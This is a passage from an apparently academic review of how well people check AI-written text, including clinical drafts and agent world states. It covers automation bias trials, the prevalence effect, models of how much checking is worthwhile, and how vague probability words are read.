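The tasks made readers vigilant to different degrees. In Biro and colleagues' study, physicians were answering patients and might come across an error while doing so. Bedi and colleagues told clinicians to look for missing content, which in effect warned them that some was missing. In Bohan's study, readers who were warned found about ten percentage points more of the faults than those who were not, so the instructions alone could explain a gap between 35% and 50%.

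Clinicians did better checking the hospital summaries than physicians did checking replies to patients, even though the summaries' sources averaged over a hundred sentences, while the replies and the messages they answered were short. This suggests that having the source open, the instructions or the scoring mattered more than length. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

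Errors were also far more common than they may be in practice. Biro and colleagues planted an error in 22% of their drafts. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors annotate LLM-written notes sentence by sentence, and the doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites that result in an audit of three commercial AI scribes, products that write a clinical note from a recorded consultation. If a world state were about as reliable, 200 statements would contain around three false ones. A checker could read for a long time without finding an error, and Biro and colleagues suspected that long runs of good drafts had dulled their physicians' attention.

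When errors are rare, people also raise more false alarms for each error they find. In Bedi and colleagues' unaided reviews, the clinicians wrongly highlighted about 28 sentences per document, or roughly a third of those that weren't omissions. At the same rates, someone checking a log of 200 entries against a state that lacks four important facts would find two of the four and raise more than 60 false alarms. A clearer rule about what belongs in the state would probably make them more selective, but a detection rate alone doesn't show how many false alarms they raise. The summaries of Biro and colleagues' study report only the misses, so it's unclear how often the physicians changed something that was already right.

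Finally, the standard for what counts as an error can affect the count more than anything else. In *One note in three*, AI reviewers examined the same 1,295 candidate errors under two instructions. They confirmed 9.3% when told to reject any candidate they could reasonably argue against, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. The size of this effect may be different for human reviewers. But the human audits that Fox and colleagues compared with their own also each applied a standard, and none measured how it affected the count.

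### Disagreement about what is missing

Clinicians often disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a program flagged 250 possible omissions in 25 LLM-written summaries of hospital stays, and two board-certified clinicians judged each one independently. At least one of them accepted 141 as clinically meaningful, but both accepted only 71. A checker's measured detection rate could therefore vary greatly depending on which clinician's list was used to score it.

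Bedi and colleagues incidentally showed how differently two clinicians can label errors. They scored the same software against each clinician's labels on a small set of doctor–patient conversations. The software missed 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's. On the longer hospital documents, the two figures were nearly the same (9.9% and 9.7%), so disagreement isn't inevitable.

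A person's own judgment can also change. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a physician who coauthored the paper graded how serious it would be to lose each of 24 facts from a note. Without seeing an AI model's grades, the physician agreed with it on three of the 15 facts it had graded as critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician changed five more grades to critical. One of these concerned a patient's cough, which looked minor alone but pointed to a possible blood clot in the lung when combined with findings in the calf. The physician may have learned something from the context or may simply have deferred to the model, and it isn't possible to tell which because the model's grades were visible during the second review.

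A written rule seems to help graders agree. Fox and colleagues measured agreement on severity with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI models scored 0.18 without a rubric, and two models with a written rubric scored 0.66. The models and the facts also differed between the two runs, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. Such a rule is easier to write for a world state than for a clinical note, which has to serve readers whose needs nobody can list in full. The designer of a cooking agent can specify in advance that the state must list every ingredient within reach, and then the missing cheese is an omission no matter who is checking.

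### Are omissions harder to find than false statements?

People who write about checking AI text commonly assume that omissions are harder for readers to notice than errors in the text, because readers see nothing to doubt. LLM judges do have much more trouble detecting omissions, so we might expect the same of people.

People, however, caught omissions about as often as other errors in two studies. Fox and colleagues class two of the four faults in Biro and colleagues' study as omissions, and report that the physicians caught a quarter to a third of both these and the plain factual errors. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians highlighted 50.4% of omissions and dealt with 47% of unsupported sentences.

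Neither comparison is strong. Biro and colleagues' result is based on about two drafts of each kind, and a difference of two physicians would change the rate for one draft by ten percentage points. Their categories also overlap. The ketoacidosis draft omitted an urgent warning, but it also wrongly told the parent that the child had a stomach bug, so a physician could have caught the error by doubting what the draft said. In the other study, clinicians marked omissions by highlighting the source and dealt with false sentences by editing the summary, and there is no reason to think that these actions are equally good signs that a clinician noticed an error.

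The common belief that omissions are hard to spot may come partly from findings that they are frequent. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in the published audits of AI scribes that Fox and colleagues compare, although the share was only 23.1% in their own audit. These shares don't show whether omissions are hard to spot, since a frequent error can still be easy to notice.

There is also reason to expect the gap to reappear when readers don't have the source. In both studies they had it, and Bedi and colleagues had their clinicians go through it and mark sentences in it. Readers who have only the state can still catch false statements from their own knowledge, as the MEDEC physicians did, but they have almost no chance of noticing an omission. Omissions are therefore probably harder to find for people who just read the state, but this is unproven for people who work through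 the source. None of these studies tested the same readers on matched omissions and false statements both with and without the source, as a study would need to do to settle the question.

Confirming an omission also requires reading more text than confirming a false statement. In another exercise, the physician who had graded the 24 facts judged ten suspected omissions that an AI panel had rejected. For eight of the ten, the researchers had printed only the relevant part of the note. The physician declined to answer two of those eight, saying of one that they would need to see more of the note. The "missing" fact could have been in another section.

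Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found 32% of them in more than one place. They then tried to build test notes by removing every trace of a chosen fact. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks, and most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. They found no published figure for how often people notice an omission when the fact is still stated elsewhere. Long world states are likely to contain such omissions. If an agent drops the line "The player is carrying the red onion" but keeps "The onion in the player's hand is fried", most readers will feel that nothing is missing. For most purposes they'll be right, but a program that looks up what the player is carrying will find an empty entry.

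## Trials of over-reliance on AI text

The physicians who sent faulty drafts to patients may have lacked the knowledge to see the errors, or they may have had it and trusted the drafts anyway. Only the second case is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research, from which it spread to studies of medical decision-support software.

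*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of the bias. A clinician may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or may fail to act because the machine gave no prompt. In the kitchen example, a checker makes the first mistake by accepting "The only exit leads east" after reading "west" in the log, and the second by never thinking about cheese because the state doesn't mention it.

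### Ignorance, trust and sensible shortcuts

A checker who accepts a false line shows automation bias only if they could have found the error and had good enough reason to look. But the log may not show whether the line is true, and the checker may have no other way of knowing. Or the system may have been right thousands of times and a wrong turn in the game may do no harm, so looking up every exit would waste time. A simple count of missed errors includes all of these cases.

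Researchers can mostly separate over-reliance from ignorance by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could revise their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so relying on CORA helped overall.

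In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (64.6%) and gave it up in 17. Unless the first answers were lucky guesses, lack of knowledge doesn't explain those 17 changes. Some may still have been reasonable, since CORA was right on about seven in eight of the questions for which the paper reports its accuracy, and a physician who is unsure has reason to defer to a source that accurate.

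### Forty-four physicians and ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources. Half got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

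Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning against a rubric. The rubric covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
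| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the harm in the cases where the advice was wrong. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole gap came from the other three, where the adjusted difference would be about 28 points rather than 14. Scores also varied more in the flawed-advice group (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), as expected if bad advice lowered the scores on some cases but not others.

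In the trial, wrong advice led to worse diagnoses, even among physicians trained to question it. It is less clear whether this was automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician given a mistaken note by a colleague might do just as badly.

The trial can't show whether the physicians trusted the AI in particular or written advice in general, because both groups had ChatGPT (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*). To find out, researchers would need a group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, under a human colleague's name. If that group's scores fell just as far, the physicians were trusting written advice in general, and only a larger fall under the AI's name would count as bias towards the machine.

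A group given no advice would instead show how well these physicians do alone. If they had scored 73% unaided, the flawed advice would not have lowered their average score, and the gap would measure how much good advice helped. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians using an LLM with physicians using only conventional resources, but it tested whether the LLM improved diagnosis, not how planted errors affect it.

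Other experiments suggest that the harm is real by this standard too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below what participants had achieved without them.

The dispute over the source hardly matters for estimating how many false lines get past a checker, but it matters a good deal for choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI are sensible if people trust machines too much, but they won't do much for readers who believe whatever they read.

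### Traffic lights for doubtful advice

The same group then tested a remedy in a trial posted in June 2026. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. This time all the physicians got the flawed recommendations, and half also saw two cues. One cue stated how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and the other rated each recommendation with a number and a coloured light.

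Three LLMs from different developers each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average set the colour of the light. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of the follow-up, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could therefore be barely noticeable, or about as large as the harm in the first trial. The two results can't show how much of that harm the cues undid, because the model, the physicians and the comparison all differed between the trials. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial also can't separate the effect of a general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes from the effect of a red light on a case where it has made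 one. The red light acts as a second opinion on the case, so it could raise scores without making physicians more careful.

A coloured light can also be wrong, turning green beside a faulty recommendation or red beside a sound one, which might lead the physician to reject it. The researchers planned to compare results across the colours, but the trial's abstract reports only the overall gain. Physicians could have done worse in the cases where the light was misleading and still improved overall.

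The experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives some reason to worry that citations can mislead checkers. When CORA was wrong and the physician thought that none of its sources supported the answer, the physician kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When the physician thought that at least one source did, that fell to 8 of 23 (34.8%). The numbers are small, and the experiment did not randomize the impression of support, so physicians who were already wavering may have read the sources more generously. But physicians also accepted more of CORA's correct answers when they thought a source supported them (76.9% against 34.0%), so they were apparently relying on the citations both when CORA was right and when it was wrong. A checker who sees a log entry cited beside a line of a world state may do the same, and a citation to step 1 would make "The red onion is raw" look well supported.

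### When errors are rare

Errors were common in all of these experiments, whereas a reliable world state might have only three false lines in 200. Those errors would be harder to catch, because people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Much of the evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of luggage. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a series of experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who reported in 2005 that searchers often miss rare items. They found in 2007 that the problem was hard to eliminate, and in 2013 that newly trained airport screeners had it too. In monitoring tasks, where a person watches for an occasional signal, detection gets worse as the signal becomes rarer and as the watch goes on, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under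 Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

Part of the effect comes from how people set their standards. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, meaning how well someone can tell a faulty item from a sound one, from the criterion, meaning how suspicious an item must look before they flag it. Suppose each line of a state gives the reader a feeling of wrongness that can be scored as a number. Sound lines average 0, false lines average 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. A reader who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, should choose a criterion that depends on how common errors are:

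criterion = 1 + ½ ln(sound lines ÷ false lines)

If half of the lines are false, the criterion is 1, and the reader catches 84% of the errors. If three lines in 200 are false, it rises to about 3.1, and the same reader, with the same eye for errors, catches 14%. To keep catching 84%, the reader would have to flag 16% of the sound lines as well, or about 31 of them, to find two or three real errors. (The averages are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.)

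A searcher also has to decide when to stop. Someone who has found nothing in the last fifty pictures tends to give up sooner on the next one. In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert reported that the rarity of targets affects two criteria in visual search, one for calling an item a target and one for quitting. The quitting criterion seems especially relevant to a long text, where a checker can stop checking lines against the log while still, in some sense, reading them.

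These experiments used pictures and simple signals, and the evidence for text is indirect. Biro and colleagues, for instance, didn't vary how often errors appeared in their drafts. A direct test would give each group a version of the same 200-line state with, say, 3, 20 or 100 false lines, then compare how many of the errors common to all versions each group found.

Adding a second checker may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low rate of rare events can end up making the same mistakes. If two people each miss half of the errors independently, together they miss a quarter, but in the worst case they miss the same errors and the total missed is still half.

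### Whether checking is worth the effort

Besides the lapses described so far, a missed error can result from a choice not to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argued that people weigh, not always consciously, the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and rely on the AI when checking isn't worth the effort.

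In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people accepted wrong answers about equally often whether or not the AI gave an explanation. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved much more work, people who got explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance further, and so did a larger payment for a correct answer. In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations when they were easy to understand or when the maze was hard.

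A maze is unusual in that anyone can check a suggested path by tracing it to see whether it hits a wall. An explanation in prose often leaves the reader with the checking still to do. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document, and those who also got an LLM-written explanation relied on the answers more and caught fewer errors than those who had only the document. This fits the cost-benefit account if the explanation made answers easier to accept but no easier to check. But unless researchers measure the effort of checking beforehand, they can make the account fit almost any result by saying that checking must have taken too much effort.

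In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) think that people often adopt an AI's judgment without examining it, which they call "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from offloading, where someone deliberately hands over a limited task, as with a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors.

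Across the three experiments, people accepted 73.2% of the faulty answers and overruled 19.7%, according to the Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Some of that acceptance was not cognitive surrender, because the questions came from an adapted test known for its tempting wrong answers, and many people would have got them wrong without help.

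The third experiment comes closest to testing the cost-benefit account. Half of its 450 participants could earn 20 cents for a correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the other participants rejected 20%. People responded to incentives more strongly here than they did with the Moses questions, but the feedback may have had more effect than the money because it showed them that the chatbot made mistakes. Even the group with incentives and feedback accepted most of the faulty advice.

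### How much checking is reasonable

To say that someone checked too little, one needs a standard for how much would have been enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives one from a simple model. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, a steady search takes κ minutes on average to find it. Fixing it then costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above the threshold

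q† = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with if it slips through. The threshold error rate is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If drafts are wrong less often than that, it is sensible not to check them, even though some errors will get through.

If 10% of drafts are wrong, the best policy is to check each one for κ ln(q/q†) minutes, or about 12, which leaves errors in 0.85% of drafts. A worker who believes that only 1% are wrong will check for less than a minute and leave errors in 8.5%. This worker spends over 11 minutes less on each draft, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft when the harm from the extra errors is also counted in minutes. In this model, over-reliance amounts to a mistaken belief about the error rate, and researchers can measure that belief.

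Lijo also tested the model on text, using an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none before. Lijo notes that this is not direct evidence about people. Lijo's model also assumes that a minute of checking is equally effective however rare errors are. Research on vigilance gives reason to doubt this, since a person who checks for 12 minutes may be paying proper attention for only four.

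### Checking a mostly correct state every day

Someone who checks the same system's state every morning soon learns that it is nearly always right, and may come to trust it too quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise gave only partial protection. The radiologists were judging images rather than text. The study also had no group that started without the ten correct suggestions, so we can't tell how much those contributed to the drop.

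Ten correct suggestions are also very weak evidence of reliability. With the costs in Lijo's example, a checker would need to check 352 drafts fully and find no errors to be 95% confident that checking could stop. For a world state, each of those checks would have to compare the state with the log. Mornings when the checker only read the state and noticed nothing wrong wouldn't count, because the checker could have missed an error. The comparisons would also have to involve the same kind of situation, because a system that is reliable in a quiet kitchen may do worse when many things change at once.

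Someone who checks a world state every day also lacks the immediate feedback that people had in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. If the checker misses a false line and it does no visible harm, nobody reports it, and the checker's estimate of the error rate gradually falls. If the cost-benefit account is right, the checker then checks less, finds fewer errors and becomes even more confident in the text.

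Over-reliance doesn't always look this bad in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The researchers could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence about single wrong details, which a physician could accept without changing the notes enough for such a test to detect. A false line about one exit in a 200-line world state is an error of that size.

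## Studies of how people interpret vague and ambiguous statements

Even a careful checker with the whole log can't say whether "The meal is nearly ready" is true until somebody decides what the statement means. By contrast, the physicians who sent faulty drafts missed errors that someone could have found by looking up the facts.

### Four faults and their repairs

A vague word has no sharp boundary. Nobody can say, for example, how much food a fridge can hold before it stops being "nearly empty". An ambiguous sentence has several readings, each of which may be sharp. A sentence with a missing reference leaves out which thing or moment it is about. A hedge commits the writer to so little that no outcome would count against it. The table shows one example of each and how to repair it.

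| Fault | Line in the state | Version a checker can test | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | The fridge is nearly empty. | The fridge contains one block of cheese and nothing else. | 5 |
| Ambiguity | The player is at the counter with the cookbook. | The player is at the counter, and the cookbook is on it. | 3 |
| Missing reference | The door is locked. | At step 4, the west door of the kitchen is locked. | 7 |
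| Hedging | There may be more food elsewhere. | The player has not yet looked for food outside the kitchen. | 5 |

The new versions use 44 words and the old ones used 24, so repairing every line would make a world state much longer. A phrase can also be both ambiguous and vague. For example, "nearly ready" has two readings, and "nearly" is vague.

Repairing the hedge this way replaces a claim about the world with a claim about what the player has done. A writer could instead give a probability, such as a 70% chance of food in another room. No single outcome can refute that, but a checker who collects many 70% claims can see whether about 70% of them come true.

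### What "serious possibility" meant

Most research on hedged wording is about words for probability. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes how a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had agreed on the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

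Kent's remedy was a short table that assigned odds to phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 percentage points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. He kept "possible", without a modifier, for important matters on which nobody had enough evidence to give odds.

In a companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they associated with 41 expressions. Sixteen expressions had a consensus, which Wark defined as at least 70% of answers falling within 10 percentage points of the most common one. For "probably", 90% of analysts answered within 10 points of 75%. Only 53% of answers for "possibly" and 49% for "serious possibility" were within 10 points of the most common answer. The policy officers, who read intelligence reports, tended to give lower odds than the analysts who wrote them.

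Wark also asked about words for quantity, which are probably more common in a world state. More than a quarter of the respondents said no numerical range suited "few" or "several", and 40% said the same of "many". The survey was informal. Its respondents worked in closely related jobs, so a more mixed group might agree even less.

A word can also be vague to a single reader. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, represented each term by a membership function, which gives every probability a value from 0 (the term doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it definitely fits). They estimated these functions by having people compare pairs. For "probable", a reader might give 0 to a 20% chance, 0.5 to a 55% chance and 1 to a 75% chance. The term is vague where the function takes intermediate values, which explains why a reader can understand a term and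 still hesitate over it.

Such measurements can also improve a vocabulary. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used them to build scales that define probability words by how people understand them. Readers understood these scales better than the official scales used by the UN's climate panel and by American and British intelligence bodies.

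### Printing the numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors intended. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term. The table below gives the median answers, with the first two groups combined in the third column.

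| Term | Panel's meaning | Median without printed range | Median with printed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed ranges, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. Printing the ranges cut the share of answers outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%, and the share of readers who put some of the terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%.

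That is a clear improvement, but two answers in five were still outside the panel's range even with the numbers on the screen. This may be partly because half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, as in "very unlikely that" heat waves "will not continue", which is easy to misread as its opposite. The separate table of definitions helped less than the printed ranges, so a glossary at the end of a world state probably wouldn't help much.

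A later study with more than 11,000 people in 24 countries found the same pattern. According to Fordham University, where Budescu worked, adding numbers doubled how often people read the most extreme terms correctly. That rate was low without the numbers. Mother Jones, in *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), gives the public's mean reading of "very unlikely" as 41%.

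Replacing a hedge with a number clarifies only how likely an event is, and the description of the event can still be vague. One of the sentences called a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation very unlikely, and Budescu and colleagues point out that readers could disagree about what counts as large and abrupt. Likewise, "There is an 80% chance that the meal is nearly ready" is no easier to check than the original line.

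### Whether a text supports a claim

Checking a state against a log means judging whether the log supports each line of the state. Builders of fact-checking datasets usually ask several people to make the same kind of judgment about each claim, which lets them measure how often those people agree.

*AmbiFC* (2021) is a dataset built around ambiguous claims. Annotators decided whether a section of a Wikipedia page supported a claim, refuted it or was neutral, and sections with evidence received five annotations. The annotators agreed completely in 63,201 cases. They were divided between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 cases, between "refuted" and "neutral" in 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" in 6,248. Disagreements about whether the text settled the claim were about five times as common as disagreements about whether it supported or refuted the claim. In a world state, the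 first kind of disagreement is about whether a line is correct or an unsupported commission error.

The three annotators in *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) compared sentences from transcripts with claims that fact-checkers had already examined. They judged whether each claim agreed with the sentence and whether it showed the sentence to be true or false. Agreement was 0.416 on the first question and 0.420 on the second, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for more than two people:

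κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, averaged over the items. Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance if everyone assigned labels at random in their overall proportions. With two equally common labels, Pₑ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.42 means 71% of pairs agree. If one of the two labels accounts for 90% of the judgments, Pₑ is 0.82, and the same kappa means 90% agree. In a mostly correct state, nearly all of that 90% agreement would be about lines that nobody doubts, so the higher figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

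### The limit on a measured detection rate

To measure a detection rate, researchers need an answer key, and someone's judgment goes into it. Suppose that two equally careful people each mark a share p of the lines as faulty. If one person's marks serve as the key, the other's score will on average be

detection rate = p + κ(1 − p)

With p at 10% and kappa at 0.42, that is 48%. In a 200-line state, each person would mark 20 lines, and they would agree on fewer than 10 of them. The second person may have read every line closely and judged some of them differently, but would score about the same as a checker who overlooks half the errors. A checker who knew the habits of whoever made the answer key could score higher without being any better at finding errors.

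The effect appears in *OmitEHR*, where the two clinicians agreed on 71 of 141 omissions. If both accepted the same number, each would have accepted 67% of the other's omissions.

*Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* settled disagreements by majority vote, or by discussion when the vote failed. More votes make an answer key more stable, but they also assign a definite answer to lines that may not have one. Planted-error studies largely avoid this problem because the researchers know what they changed. But the planted errors have to be clear, so the detection rates provide little information about vague lines. A study of real states could let checkers mark lines as untestable, and could report those lines separately.

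### Agent-BRACE and its seven labels

A system can also remove some of the disagreement by writing its state differently. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into one LLM that maintains a belief state and another that chooses actions. At each step, the first LLM reads the goal, its previous belief state and the new observation, then writes a list of single claims, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second LLM receives the goal, the list and the latest observation but none of the earlier history, so it depends on the list much as Gao and colleagues' strict model depends on its state.

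The agent uses the finer labels. With Qwen3-4B as the LLM, it won an average of 79.3% of its text games, but only 65.3% when the researchers limited the labels to "confirmed" and "unknown". A trained agent that read the raw history won 74.0%.

The format would also help a human checker. Each line makes one claim, and the writer has to pick a degree of certainty for it. The prompt requires an entry for every known exit and every object that matters to the goal, which should make omissions easier to see. It reserves "confirmed" for what the agent has observed this turn and "almost certain" for earlier observations that nothing has since contradicted, so a reader who knows this can tell which lines might be out of date.

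But the labels have two conflicting definitions. In the prompt, they describe evidence, and "unknown" means that there is none. To score the states, Singh and colleagues turned the labels into probabilities, with "confirmed" near 1, "possible" at 0.5 and "unknown" near 0, so a claim without evidence was treated as almost certainly false. An LLM judge found that 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true early on and 54% later. This is a serious error under the probability definition but no error under the evidence definition.

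Even with one definition, a reader would need to know whether the labels are calibrated, meaning that claims turn out true as often as their labels imply. The top two labels did well, with at least 91% of "almost certain" claims and 95% of "confirmed" ones true. Singh and colleagues scored all the labels together with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. They describe this as better than chance, but giving every claim a probability of 50% would score 0.25, which is better than 0.28.

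The way "unknown" was treated may explain much of that poor result. If 54% of the claims labelled "unknown" are true, they score an average of 0.54 when the label means a probability of 0, and 0.25 when it means an even chance. The training is a more lasting concern, because Singh and colleagues rewarded the model for spreading its claims evenly over the seven labels, whatever the evidence. This could push the model to call a plain observation "probable".

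One of Singh and colleagues' examples looks like a case of this. The agent is in a pantry and has just read that a wooden shelf has nothing on it. Its belief state lists the shelf as "probable" and "currently empty as observed", but the next line lists whether the shelf contains anything as unknown. Singh and colleagues present the example as correct labelling and praise the second line for not inventing contents. No one tested human readers on these states, but the example suggests that splitting a state into short labelled claims won't stop people from overlooking a contradiction between neighbouring lines.

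Readers would also have to keep seven words in order, and half of Budescu and colleagues' volunteers got some of the panel's terms out of order even with ranges printed beside them. "Possible" is likely to be especially troublesome, because it is in the middle of Agent-BRACE's scale, where Kent didn't want it, and Wark's respondents disagreed about what it meant.

### When the evidence is itself imprecise

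A vague line is sometimes the accurate one, as the repaired fridge line shows. The kitchen log records a block of cheese in the fridge, but not whether the player saw everything inside. "And nothing else" therefore goes beyond what the log supports, so the repair has turned an untestable line into a commission error.

Campaigners for clearer wording accepted this point. Kent gave up an earlier scale of 11 phrases because it drew finer distinctions than the intelligence could justify. Budescu and colleagues hold that a statement should be as precise as its evidence. Budescu (2016) proposed that the climate panel give each term a default range, such as 60% to 85% for "likely", which authors could narrow when they had good enough data. Li and colleagues note that text worlds rarely have a single correct next state, so a very exact prediction may be no more accurate than a looser one.

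These are good arguments for imprecision, but an imprecise statement can still be testable. "There are between two and five onions" leaves the exact number open but sets clear limits, unlike "There are several onions." "At step 3, the player saw a block of cheese in the fridge" makes no claim about what else is inside, and a checker can confirm it from one log entry. So a writer can usually be honest about weak evidence without using a vague word.

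The objection is stronger where the subject has no natural boundaries, as when a state describes a patient as "improving" or relations between two countries as "cooling". A designer could set a threshold, but readers might mistake that choice for a fact about the patient. The state could at least list the observations behind the word. A checker could then verify those observations, but would still have to judge whether the word fits them, and other people might not share that judgment.

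Kent's use of "possible" on its own is also defensible for important matters with no estimated odds, but he warned that readers stop noticing the word when a report uses it for trivial matters. Almost anything could be in a room the agent hasn't entered, so a world state would need to reserve "possible" for the few things that could change what the agent should do next.

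## How long checking takes and how the time grows

Even when every line of a state is clear enough to test, a checker has to read the state, compare each statement with the source, search the source for facts the state leaves out, and look for statements that contradict each other. The time each task takes grows with a different quantity, so a state that takes twice as long to read can take much more than twice as long to check.

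### A formula for the cost

Suppose a state has n statements of w words each, and the checker reads r words a minute. Checking one statement against the log takes c minutes. The log has H entries, and deciding whether the state has wrongly left one of them out takes h minutes. Comparing two statements with each other takes p minutes. The whole check then takes

time = nw/r + cn + hH + pn(n − 1)/2

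The first two terms grow in proportion to the state. The third grows with the history, even if the state stays the same size. For example, an agent that has spent a month in one kitchen has a long log, but the kitchen takes no longer to describe than it did at the start. The last term grows roughly with the square of the number of statements, because each new statement could contradict any earlier one.

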